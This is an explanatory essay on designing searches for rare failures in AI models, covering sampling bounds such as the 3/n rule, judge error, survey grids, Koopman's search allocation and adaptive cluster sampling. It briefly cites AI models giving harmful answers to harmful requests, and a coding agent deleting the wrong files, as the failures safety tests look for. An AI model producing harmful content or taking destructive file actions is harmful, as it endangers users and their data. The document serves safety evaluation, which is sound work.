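# Designing searches for rare, clustered failures in the input space of AI models

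## Failure regions, prevalence and the limits of random testing

An AI model can work well on almost all inputs and still fail on a small share of them. For example, a chatbot might explain how to make a poison, or a coding agent might delete the wrong files. Testing for such rare failures is a sampling problem, because the tester can't try every possible input and must choose where to use a limited number of tests. That number is usually tiny compared with the number of queries the model will receive. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, say that ordinary test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models receive billions a day.

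Ecologists counting a rare plant, prospectors drilling for ore and engineers estimating the chance of an accident all faced this problem before language models existed. Many of their methods work best when the rare thing is clustered. How much these methods could add to the testing of AI models depends on how well a tester can do by drawing inputs at random and counting failures.

### What "rare" means

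An input distribution D assigns a probability D(x) to each possible input x. D might describe the messages people send a chatbot in an ordinary week, or the requests of users who are trying to misuse it. The same failure can occur once in a million inputs under the first distribution and once in ten under the second, so a failure rate means very little without a stated D.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and the same input can produce a good answer on one run and a failure on the next. Write q(x) for the probability that a single run on input x fails; Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. The prevalence p is then the probability that the model fails on a random input from D:

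p = Σ D(x) q(x), summing over all inputs x.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies a simpler case in which the model always outputs its top-ranked word. In that case q(x) is either 0 or 1, so p is the total probability of the failing inputs.

A small p, such as 1 in 100,000, can arise in two ways. One input in 100,000 may fail every time while the rest never fail, or every input may fail once in 100,000 runs. Users would see the same number of failures either way, but a tester benefits from trying many inputs in the first case and can simply rerun any one input in the second, because all inputs are equally likely to fail. A failure region, meaning a set of inputs that lie close together and on which the model fails, exists only to the extent that q(x) is higher in some places than in others.

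Real models mix the two. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests and used a program to judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it instead sampled 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

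### What direct sampling can do

Direct sampling means drawing inputs at random from D, running the model once on each and counting failures. Each test passes with probability 1 − p. If the draws are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

When the model fails on every input in a region and p is the region's probability, this is also the plan's detection probability, which is the chance of hitting the region at least once if it exists.

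A run of n tests with no failures still gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate p, which is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, or about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule, for samples above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a feared complication. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to AI safety tests. Zero failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

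If some tests do fail, the natural estimate of p is the share that failed. Its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divide by p and the relative error comes out at about 1/√(np). Only the expected number of failures, np, matters. For p = 1 in 100,000:

| Tests (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 316% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% | 58% |
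| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically certain | 10% |

If the true failure rate p is 1 in 100,000, a run of 10,000 random tests will find no failures about nine times in ten. By the 3/n rule, the tester can then conclude only that p is below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the true value. If the developer releases the model on that evidence and it receives 100 million queries a day from the same distribution, it will fail about 1,000 times a day. The tester would have needed 299,572 tests (Kaur's exact figure) for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure before release, and millions for a usable estimate of the rate.

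Direct sampling does not work for much rarer failures. Wu and Hilton point out that when the failure probability p is well below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the observed failure rate is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, treat probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion as computationally out of reach. Rarity also makes it hard to train a program to recognise failures and steer the search, because ordinary runs supply only one example to learn from per 1/p attempts (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

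Large companies have larger samples, so they can detect rarer failures, but there is still a limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying old conversations with a new model, and puts the limit of the method in its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. In the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out new kinds of misbehaviour above some rate. They assumed their audit would notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. With about 700,000 samples, the lowest rate they could rule out was 2.86 in 100,000. This is nearly seven times the 0.43 in 100,000 that the 3/n rule would have given under less realistic assumptions.

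All of these figures assume independent draws. Real test sets often break this assumption because test writers produce many prompts from one template or run each prompt several times. If the tests come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, then n tests provide only about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Kaur's example, groups of 10 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a divisor of 1.9.

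The formula also shows that, for measuring prevalence, running a fresh input is always at least as useful as rerunning an old one, provided both take the same resources. When each input either always fails or never does, repeats of one input have ρ = 1 and every run after the first adds no information. When all inputs share the same q, ρ is 0 and a repeat is as useful as a fresh input.

### Clustering, shapes and distance

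The direct-sampling formulas do not depend on where the failing inputs lie, because prevalence is a sum and the order of its terms doesn't matter. Every figure in the table above would be the same whether the failing inputs were all in one corner of the input space or scattered evenly across it.

For decades, software testers have described a faulty program by its failure rate, the share of all possible inputs that fail, and its failure pattern, where those inputs lie and what shapes they form. Both are fixed before testing but unknown to the tester, according to *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020). The standard patterns are block, strip and point. In the sketch below, each square holds 36 possible inputs to a program that takes two numbers, and # marks an input on which the program fails.

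```
   block           strip           point

. . . . . .     . . . . . #     . # . . . .
. . . . . .     . . . . # .     . . . . # .
. # # # . .     . . . # . .     # . . . . .
. # # # . .     . . # . . .     . . . # . .
. . . . . .     . # . . . .     . . . . . #
. . . . . .     # . . . . .     . # . . . .
```

A block is a compact clump, and a strip is long and narrow. The strip here could come from a fault that causes a failure whenever the two numbers add up to a particular value. Point failures are isolated. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) sorts other shapes into these categories, so a circle counts as a block and a thin ellipse as a strip. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (2019) reports that the researchers who drew up the categories thought blocks and strips were probably more common than points. Studies of real software faults can check this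 claim.

Six of the 36 inputs fail in each square, so a random draw fails with probability 1/6 in all three. The squares differ in how much one test reveals about neighbouring cells. With a block, if a cell fails, its neighbours are much more likely to fail too, and if it passes, they are somewhat less likely to fail. With isolated points, the neighbours of a failure are no more likely to fail than any other cell. Only a design that uses location can exploit information about neighbours. It might spread tests apart so that no large gap remains, or it might be adaptive, using earlier results to decide where to test next.

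A search that uses the location of failures needs a measure of distance between inputs, which somebody has to choose. For a program that takes two numbers, Euclidean distance often works. The choice is less obvious for prompts, because two requests can share nearly every word and ask for different things, or ask for the same thing in different languages. Failures that are close together under one distance may be scattered under another, so whether failures cluster depends on both the model and the distance chosen.

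### Finding failures and measuring prevalence

A tester may want to find failures so that someone can fix them, or to measure p so that someone can decide whether the model is safe enough to release. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists these as separate tasks for autonomous systems. Williams and colleagues describe safety tests before release as serving both purposes at once, but one sample rarely serves both well.

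Suppose a suspicious region makes up 0.1% of D, 1% of the inputs in it fail, and nothing fails elsewhere, so that p is again 1 in 100,000. A tester who puts 5,000 of 10,000 tests in the region can expect about 50 failures, whereas direct sampling with all 10,000 had a 9.5% chance of finding any. This is an excellent way to find failures, but 50 failures in 10,000 tests is a rate of 0.5%, and anyone who takes that rate as the prevalence will overstate it by a factor of 500.

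The tester can correct the estimate by multiplying the 1% failure rate inside the region by the region's 0.1% share of D. This requires knowing the inclusion probability of each group of inputs, which is the chance that it enters the sample under the design. Importance weights make the same correction input by input. The other 5,000 tests all passed, but this only puts an upper bound of 3/5,000, or 60 in 100,000, on the failure rate outside the region. So even after finding many failures, the tester cannot tell whether p is nearer 1 or 60 in 100,000.

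Gaps of this size occur in practice. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of the violence prompts in that set, but in real use the rate for violence was 13.7 per 100,000 turns, more than 1,200 times lower. For extremism, the model gave no unsafe answers on the set, but the rate in real use was 4.6 per 100,000 turns. So hand-picked prompts usually overstate prevalence, but they can also miss failures that the people choosing them did not anticipate. Kaur points out that in the extreme case, where nearly all real use falls in a region almost never sampled under the test distribution, a clean test result puts no upper bound on failures in use.

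A sample that gives a good estimate of the failure rate can still miss many of the inputs that can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts through the model Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, and then, in a separate experiment, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the average rate on these prompts, but they identified only about half as many prompts that can fail.

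### When the judge is wrong

So far a failure has been something the tester can simply see. In practice a judge, either a person or another program, decides whether each answer is a failure, and judges make mistakes. Let r be the share of real failures that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The rate the judge reports is then

reported rate = r p + f (1 − p).

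When p is small, the second term can be much larger than the first. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a study of rule-breaking content at Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) consider a case where p and f are both 0.1% and about half of everything the judge flags is a false alarm. At p = 1 in 100,000, the same judge would flag about 101 of every 100,000 answers, and about 100 of those would be false alarms. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the difficulty to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

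Solving the equation for p gives a correction, (reported rate − f) / (r − f), which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, with r and f estimated from a calibration set of answers whose true status is known. The correction needs an estimate of f whose uncertainty is smaller than p. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of review comments were similar and was right on 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs. That puts f at 3.2%, and the correction sets any reported rate below 3.2% to zero. By the 3/n rule, showing that f is below 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 good answers on which the judge raises no false alarm, a sample as large as the search itself.

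When searching for failures, missed failures are a worse problem than false alarms. In 300,000 tests, a judge with f = 0.1% would raise about 300 false alarms alongside three real failures, and a person can reread those 303 answers. Nobody will reread the 299,697 that passed, so any failures among them would go unnoticed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge of transaction agents that caught roughly a fifth of the failures. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, and no correction can recover a failure rate from zero flags. A judge with r = 0.2 also cuts the effective p to a fifth, so the search needs 1.5 million tests instead of 300,000.

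Repeated runs also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, which could have inflated the 74% that Angell and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B. A judge that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would, with 10,000 answers per request, flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests that a model handles perfectly. But their judge flagged only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. Unless it errs much more often on Llama's answers than on Olmo's, most of the 74% must be real failures.

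## Mathematical results on where to look: survey grids and search theory

Direct sampling ignores where failures lie, but a tester who expects them to cluster can choose where to test. Two older fields have worked out how to do this. Prospectors and pollution surveyors calculated how likely an evenly spaced grid is to hit a hidden patch of a given size. Naval analysts calculated how to divide a limited search among places that are not equally likely to hold the target. Both fields try to maximise the probability of detection, but their methods don't estimate prevalence.

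### Grids for finding a hidden patch

A prospector who can afford only a limited number of drill holes wants to know how large an ore body the holes could miss. Savinskii (1965), in *Method of Computing the Tables*, calculated this for elliptical bodies under a rectangular grid, and in 1969 Singer and Wickman published tables for square, rectangular and hexagonal grids. In 1972 Singer wrote ELIPGRID, a punch-card program to do the calculation. *ELIPGRID-PC* (Davidson, 1994) describes how the method spread to pollution surveys, where the hidden patch is called a hot spot. Zirschky and Gilbert used the program to draw graphs for surveys of chemical and nuclear waste sites, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made tables from the graphs.

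Take a square grid with spacing G and a test at every corner, and suppose the failure region is a circle of radius R. If the tester picks the grid's starting point at random, the centre of the region is equally likely to fall anywhere in a grid cell. A test hits the region when that centre lies within R of a corner. So draw a circle of radius R around each of the cell's four corners. A quarter of each circle lies inside the cell, and as long as R is at most G/2 the quarters don't overlap. Together they cover an area of πR² in a cell of area G², which gives

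detection probability = πR²/G².

If the same number of tests are placed at random, an average of πR²/G² land in the region, so by the direct-sampling formula the detection probability is about 1 − exp(−πR²/G²). The table compares this with the detection probability for the grid. For radii above G/2 the circles overlap, so the grid figures are corrected for the area that the simple formula would count twice.

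| Radius of region | Grid | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 G | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 G | 19.6% | 17.8% |
| 0.50 G | 78.5% | 54.4% |
| 0.56 G | 90% | 63% |
| 0.71 G | 100% | 79% |

A grid does better because random tests sometimes hit the same region twice and leave gaps elsewhere. When the region is much smaller than the gaps between tests, random tests almost never hit it twice, so a grid has almost no advantage.

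When failures are rare, spreading tests evenly usually improves little on random sampling. Suppose all inputs in a square are equally likely and the failure region makes up 1 in 100,000 of them. Random sampling with 10,000 tests has a 9.5% chance of hitting the region, and no arrangement of those tests can raise that above 10%, because each test adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a hit. Software testers have found the same limit on even spreading. A grid does much better than random sampling only when the number of tests gets close to one over the region's share of inputs. With 100,000 tests, a square grid would hit a circular region of this size about 91% of the time, against 63% for random sampling.

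*Standard Practice for Detecting Hot Spots Using Point-Net (Grid) Search Patterns* (2022), from the international standards body ASTM, reports that a triangular grid is at most 6% more likely to hit a target of unknown orientation than a square grid with the same number of points. If the surveyor needs two hits before accepting a result, random points work better than a grid for small targets, because a grid can't hit a target twice when the target is narrower than the grid spacing.

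### Long thin regions, and the smallest region a grid can find

For an ellipse whose long axis is no longer than the grid spacing, the detection probability is again the target's area divided by the area of a grid cell, so a thin ellipse is as easy to hit as a circle of the same area. Once the ellipse is longer than the spacing, its direction also matters, because a long target lying along a row of the grid may contain several grid points while a neighbouring target contains none.

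A surveyor who knows which way a long target points can stretch the grid in that direction. ASTM gives an example with a target 200 feet long and 100 feet wide. A grid of diamonds about 348 feet long and 100 feet across, pointing the same way as the target, hits it with 90% probability. By the same geometry, a square grid with the same number of points, lined up with the target, would hit it about 70% of the time, compared with 59% for random points. So most of the gain over random points in this example comes from knowing the target's shape and direction, and someone testing a language model would rarely know either.

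Surveyors also fix the grid and the detection probability they want, then solve for the smallest region they would detect with that probability. For a 90% chance of detection on a square grid with spacing G, the smallest circle has a radius of about 0.56 G. With 10,000 tests in a grid over a unit square, G is 0.01, so this circle has a radius of 0.0056 and covers about 1/10,000 of the square. If the tests were placed at random, the circle would have to cover 2.3/10,000 of the square to have the same chance of being detected.

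Even if all 10,000 tests pass, a region of this size could still exist. The probability that it does depends on how plausible it was before testing. A tester who gave it a 50% chance beforehand should now give it (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%.

The geometry is easy to get wrong in code. When Davidson moved ELIPGRID to personal computers, the original program failed to reproduce some of its own published results for rectangular grids because one line of code did not match the equation behind it. For some triangular grids, it gave negative probabilities of missing the target. Davidson (1995), in *Monte Carlo Tests of the ELIPGRID-PC Algorithm*, then checked a corrected version by dropping thousands of ellipses at random onto a simulated grid and counting the hits. The program and the simulation agreed to within 0.5% in 319 of 320 cases and differed by about 1% in the other, which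 involved a very thin ellipse. A tester can estimate the chance of detection for any design in the same way, even without a formula, by placing an invented failure region at random many times and counting how often the planned tests would hit it.

### Tests that land in the region and miss it

These results assume that a test inside the region always reveals the failure. If the model fails on 60% of runs in the region and the judge detects 80% of failures, a test there does not detect a failure with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.

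Sego and Wilson (2007), in *Accounting for False Negatives in Hotspot Detection*, extended the grid calculation to cover such misses. Let η be the chance that a single test inside the region misses it. If k tests land in the region and their errors are independent, at least one reveals the failure with probability 1 − ηᵏ. The circles around the corners of a cell show how often each k occurs. A region centred where two circles overlap takes two hits, and so on. Writing Aₖ for the area of the cell in which the centre would produce k hits,

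detection probability = Σ (Aₖ/G²)(1 − ηᵏ), summing over k.

When R is at most G/2, there is never more than one hit, so the formula reduces to (1 − η)πR²/G². With η = 0.5, the 78.5% in the table drops to 39%.

Imperfect tests reduce the detection probability less for a wider region because it contains more grid points. At R = 0.71G, every possible region contains at least one grid point, and 57% contain two. With η = 0.5, the detection probability is 0.43 × 0.5 + 0.57 × 0.75, or 64%, compared with 100% for a perfect test. At R = 2G, a region contains about a dozen grid points, and Sego and Wilson calculate a detection probability of 99.98% even with tests that miss half the time.

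Running every input twice to guard against misses would halve the number of locations tested. In the case with R = 0.71 G, this lowers the detection probability from 64% to 59%, so fresh inputs work better here, as they do for measuring prevalence.

The independence assumption may not hold. If a judge never detects a certain kind of failure, a dozen tests that hit the region will all pass. Sego and Wilson also assume that η is known and the same for every test, which would be hard to establish for a failure nobody has seen yet.

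### Why grids break down in many dimensions

A drill site has two coordinates, but prompts can differ in topic, language, length, tone and many other ways, and the vectors that programs use to compare texts typically have hundreds of coordinates.

A circle of radius 0.1 fills 3.1% of a unit square, but a ball of the same radius fills only π⁵/120 × 0.1¹⁰ of a ten-dimensional unit cube, or about 2.5 parts in 10 billion. A square grid needs about 50 points to be certain of hitting the circle, while a cubic grid needs 250⁵ points, or nearly a trillion, to be certain of hitting the ten-dimensional ball. With 10,000 tests, both a grid and random sampling have at most about a 3 in a million chance of hitting that ball.

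Random sampling can still find some failure regions in ten dimensions. A region that fills 1 in 100,000 of the ten-dimensional cube is as easy to hit at random as one that fills the same share of a square, but its radius is 0.29, compared with 0.0018 for the circle in the square. With more dimensions, a region that extends a reasonable distance in every direction may still contain too small a share of the inputs to be found this way.

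A grid can do far worse than random points. Suppose a failure depends on only two of the ten coordinates and occurs whenever those two fall inside a circle of radius 0.1. The failure region fills 3.1% of the cube, and 100 random tests hit it with 96% probability. A grid with two values per coordinate uses 1,024 tests, but they contain only four combinations of the two coordinates that matter, each repeated 256 times, so the grid detects the failure with at most 13% probability.

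Prompts pose a further obstacle because most points in a space of text vectors don't correspond to any sentence a person could write. It is more practical to divide prompts into categories and decide how many tests to give each category.

### Koopman's allocation problem

Survey designers also treat some places as more suspicious than others. PNNL's *Detecting Hot Spots*, a guide to survey software from a US government laboratory, advises sampling the most likely places first and laying a grid only if that finds nothing. The US Navy needed to find submarines, and the mathematician Bernard Koopman worked out for it how much effort to spend on the most likely places. He wrote up the results in a confidential report in 1946, and Koopman (1957) is a reworked version of one of its chapters.

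Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the probability that a random search misses its target. A searcher travels a path of length L through an area A and can detect a target within a strip of width W. If the path is divided into N short pieces placed at random, the searcher detects the target on each piece with probability WL/(NA). The probability of missing it on every piece is therefore (1 − WL/(NA))ᴺ, which is close to e^(−WL/A) for large N. This is the direct-sampling formula with the area swept, WL, in place of the number of tests.

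For AI tests, suppose the failure region lies in exactly one of several prompt categories. Let pᵢ be the tester's prior probability that it is category i (a degree of belief, not a prevalence). Let zᵢ be the effort spent there, and wᵢ the rate at which effort reveals the failure if the region is there. The problem is to choose the zᵢ, for a fixed total effort, so as to maximise

Σ pᵢ(1 − e^(−wᵢzᵢ)).

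A little more effort in category i adds to the detection probability at the rate pᵢwᵢe^(−wᵢzᵢ). This rate starts at pᵢwᵢ and falls as effort accumulates. If two categories were both receiving tests and their rates differed, the tester could do better by moving some effort to the one with the higher rate. At the optimum, therefore, every category that receives effort has the same rate, λ, and any category that starts at or below λ receives nothing. Setting pᵢwᵢe^(−wᵢzᵢ) = λ and solving gives

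zᵢ = max(0, ln(pᵢwᵢ/λ)/wᵢ),

where λ takes whatever value makes the efforts add up to the total.

Suppose a tester believes a failure region lies among prompts about cyberattacks with probability 0.6, fraud with probability 0.3, or privacy with probability 0.1. Every w is 1 and the total effort is 2. If one test in the right category has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the failure, a unit of effort is 1,000 tests and the total is 2,000. Spreading effort over all three categories would require λ = 0.135, but the marginal return on privacy starts at only 0.1, so privacy gets no effort. Dividing the effort between the other two gives λ = 0.156.

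| Plan | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Privacy | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's rule | 1.35 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.588 |
| Proportional to the prior | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.573 |
| Equal effort | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.487 |

The optimal plan is only slightly better than the proportional plan, though both are much better than equal effort. Perhaps more surprisingly, the optimal plan uses the first 693 tests only on cyberattacks, then adds fraud, and adds privacy only once the total passes about 2,890.

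The best place to start testing depends on how easily a category's failures can be revealed, as well as on its prior. If failures in the privacy category were ten times as easy to reveal, with w = 10, then pᵢwᵢ would be 1 for privacy and the first tests should go there. Privacy would need only about 177 of the 2,000 tests, because a short search would nearly settle whether it contained failures. The tester can also multiply each pᵢ by the harm a missed failure would do, for the same reason that ASTM advises sampling more densely where a miss would be more dangerous.

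The exponential formula suits tests drawn independently. It would be wrong for working through a short fixed list of prompts without repeats, where each new test is as likely to succeed as the last. *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (de Guenin, 1961) noted that the formula has drawbacks outside some military uses and extended the theory to other detection laws.

### Updating after a search that finds nothing

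If the tester runs all 2,000 tests by Koopman's rule and every one passes, then by Bayes' rule the new probability of each category is proportional to pᵢe^(−wᵢzᵢ). This value is 0.156 for both cyberattacks and fraud, and remains 0.1 for privacy. Rescaled to add up to one, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.38 and 0.24. The tester no longer has a reason to prefer cyberattacks to fraud, and should split any further tests equally between them until their probabilities fall to that of privacy.

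Hong (2022), in *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans*, proved that this levelling happens generally in a continuous space. If the detection law is exponential with the same rate everywhere, the updated probability density is flat across the area searched so far. Barker (1977), in *Information Theory and the Optimal Detection Search*, found that under an exponential law the plan with the best chance of detection also leaves the least informative distribution if it fails.

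For this problem, a tester who updates after every pass does no better than one who fixes the whole plan beforehand. Engler recounts Koopman's proof that if a search finds nothing and the searcher then divides extra effort in the best way, the total effort in each area is the same as if the larger budget had been known from the start. Until the search succeeds, every result is a pass, so the tester can plan for it in advance. An adaptive design can help only if the results carry more information, such as a severity score that shows some passes were close to failures.

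The tester may also doubt that any failure region exists. This doubt scales all the pᵢ down together, so the plan stays the same, but a clean result then lowers the tester's probability that a region exists. If that probability started at 50%, the 2,000 passes bring it down to 29%.

### When the prior is wrong

The detection probability of 0.588 is an average over the tester's beliefs about where the region is. The region is actually in one category, and the chance of finding it depends only on the effort spent there. Hong (2025), in *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan*, calls this chance the true detection probability, as opposed to the subjective probability that the plan maximises. The true values in the example are as follows.

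| Plan | Region in cyberattacks | Region in fraud | Region in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopman's rule | 74% | 48% | 0% |
| Proportional to the prior | 70% | 45% | 18% |
| Equal effort | 49% | 49% | 49% |

Koopman's optimal plan therefore beats equal effort only if the region is in the category the tester thought most likely. If the tester had the probabilities backwards, and the correct ones were 0.6 for privacy and 0.1 for cyberattacks, Koopman's plan would find the region 22% of the time, compared with 31% for the proportional plan and 49% for equal effort.

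Hong proves that, under mild conditions, for any prior there is another whose optimal plan has a higher true detection probability at every moment. The proof for categories has two cases. If some category has a higher prior than the one holding the target, swapping the two priors moves effort to the target's category. If the target's category already has the highest prior, raising that prior further improves detection, provided the plan wasn't already putting all its effort there. In a continuous space, raising the probability density at the target's true location always increases the effort there.

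Hong concludes that finding a plan that maximises the true detection probability remains an unsolved problem. I don't think it can be solved in that form, because a better prior is one that puts more weight on the target's actual location, which the searcher doesn't know. Because effort is limited, each test added to one category leaves less effort for the others, so no single plan is best for every possible location. The theorem is more useful as a warning against quoting a figure like 0.588 as if it were a measured property of the test plan.

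The worst case is a prior of zero on the place where the target lies, because the true detection probability is then zero however large the budget. Hong cites the early search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370, which disappeared in 2014, as a case where misinformation made the search model wrong. A small prior can have the same effect when the budget is limited, as it does for privacy in the example.

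I would usually choose the proportional plan over the optimal one, because nobody knows much about where a new model will fail. In the example, the proportional plan lowers the subjective detection probability by only 1.5 percentage points and gives an 18% chance of finding a region that Koopman's rule would certainly miss. However, it only helps find failures in categories the tester has thought to list.

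## Calculations on fully known populations: adaptive cluster sampling

Search theory plans a search only up to its first success. A tester who has just found a failure usually wants to try similar inputs next, but simply counting the extra failures would overstate prevalence. *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (Thompson, 1989 preprint; journal article 1990) describes a survey design that follows up on hits and still gives an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over all the samples the surveyor might have drawn. Thompson tried the design on small populations in which every value is known, so its errors can be calculated exactly.

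### Networks and edge units

The surveyor divides the population into N units, such as squares on a map, and decides which units are neighbours. If A is a neighbour of B, B must be a neighbour of A. The surveyor also sets a condition, for example that a square contains at least one bird. The survey then has three steps.

1. Draw n units at random and test them.
2. Wherever a unit meets the condition, test all its neighbours.
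3. If any of those neighbours meets the condition, test its neighbours too, and continue until no new unit meets it.

In the sketch below, neighbours are squares that share a side. A # marks a unit that meets the condition, and an e marks a unit that doesn't but borders one that does.

```
. . . . . . .
. . e e . . .
. e # # e . .
. e # # # e .
. . e e e . .
. . . . . . .
```

The five # units form a network, so if the first sample contains any one of them, the survey tests all five. It also tests the nine units marked e, which Thompson calls edge units. If the first sample contains only an edge unit, the survey adds no more units, because an edge unit doesn't meet the condition.

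Suppose these five units are the only failures in a population of 400, so the true failure rate is 1.25%. A first sample of 10 units has an 11.9% chance of hitting the network. If it does, the surveyor finds five failures among about 23 tested units, a rate of 22%, and otherwise finds none. The plain mean of all tested units therefore averages about 2.6%, more than double the true rate.

### Two unbiased estimates

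Thompson removes this bias with two estimators adapted from older ones for samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. The modified Hansen–Hurwitz estimator replaces the value of each of the n units in the first sample with the mean of its whole network, then averages these n means. A unit that doesn't meet the condition counts as a network of one.

The modified Horvitz–Thompson estimate counts each network once and divides its total by its inclusion probability. For a network of m units this is

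α = 1 − C(N − m, n)/C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b units from a. The fraction is the probability that all n draws miss the network. The estimate of the population mean is then

(1/N) Σ (network total)/α, summing over the networks that the first sample hit.

In the 400-unit example, this gives 5/(400 × 0.119), or 10.5%, after a hit and zero otherwise, which averages 1.25%.

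Both estimates leave out edge units unless the first sample contained them. The surveyor can't calculate an edge unit's true inclusion probability, because the unit may also border an undiscovered network.

Thompson's smallest example has five units in a row with the values 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1000, and a mean of 202.6. If a sampled unit has a value of at least 5, the surveyor also samples the units on either side, so 10 and 1000 form a network and 2 is its edge unit. If the first sample of two units contains 1 and 1000, the surveyor adds 10 and then 2. The network has a total of 1010 and a mean of 505, so the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is (1 + 505)/2 = 253. For the Horvitz–Thompson estimate, the network has inclusion probability 1 − C(3, 2)/C(5, 2) = 0.7 and a single unit has 1 − C(4, 2)/C(5, 2) = 0.4, which gives (1/0.4 + 1010/0.7)/5 = 289.07. The table covers all ten possible first samples.

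| First sample | Units added | Plain mean | Hansen–Hurwitz | Horvitz–Thompson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 | none | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0 and 2 | none | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 and either 10 or 1000 | the rest of the network, and 2 | 253.25 | 253.00 | 289.07 |
| 0 and either 10 or 1000 | the rest of the network, and 2 | 253.00 | 252.50 | 288.57 |
| 2 and either 10 or 1000 | the rest of the network | 337.33 | 253.50 | 289.57 |
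| 10 and 1000 | 2 | 337.33 | 505.00 | 288.57 |
| Average over all ten | | 202.75 | 202.60 | 202.60 |
| Mean squared error | | 18,660 | 22,862 | 17,418 |

A random sample with the same average number of tests, 3.1, would have a mean squared error of 24,359. The plain mean does quite well here, with a bias of 0.15. Its bias matters much more when the network is a small part of the population, as in the 400-unit example.

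Thompson also shows how to improve either estimate by averaging it over every first sample that would have led to the same set of tested units. This lowers the Hansen–Hurwitz error to 18,645 but barely changes the Horvitz–Thompson error. *On Admissibility in Bipartite Incidence Graph Sampling* (2024) proves that the improved Horvitz–Thompson estimate is admissible, meaning that no other estimator in its class is at least as precise on every population and more precise on some. When all edge units have the value zero, as they do with pass/fail results, averaging leaves the Horvitz–Thompson estimate unchanged.

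### Three populations of 400 cells

Thompson then compared the design with random sampling on three populations, each a 20 × 20 grid. In the first, 190 objects lie in 21 cells. The second has the same 21 occupied cells but records only whether each cell is occupied, so it is a pass/fail population. In the third, 189 objects lie in 9 cells that form two tight clumps, with 82 objects in one cell and 86 in another.

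The table shows the design's relative efficiency, which is the variance under random sampling divided by the variance under the design. The random sample has as many tests as the design uses on average, including follow-ups. Random sampling is better when the value is below 1.

| First sample | 21 cells, counts (Horvitz–Thompson) | 9 cells, counts (Horvitz–Thompson) | 21 cells, pass/fail (Horvitz–Thompson) | 21 cells, pass/fail (Hansen–Hurwitz) |
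|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.69 |
| 200 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 9.5 | 0.79 |

With 9 occupied cells and varied counts, adaptive cluster sampling is 2.8 to 13.9 times as efficient as random sampling. With pass/fail values, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimate is worse than random sampling at every sample size, and the Horvitz–Thompson estimate matches random sampling only when the first sample reaches 50, an eighth of the population.

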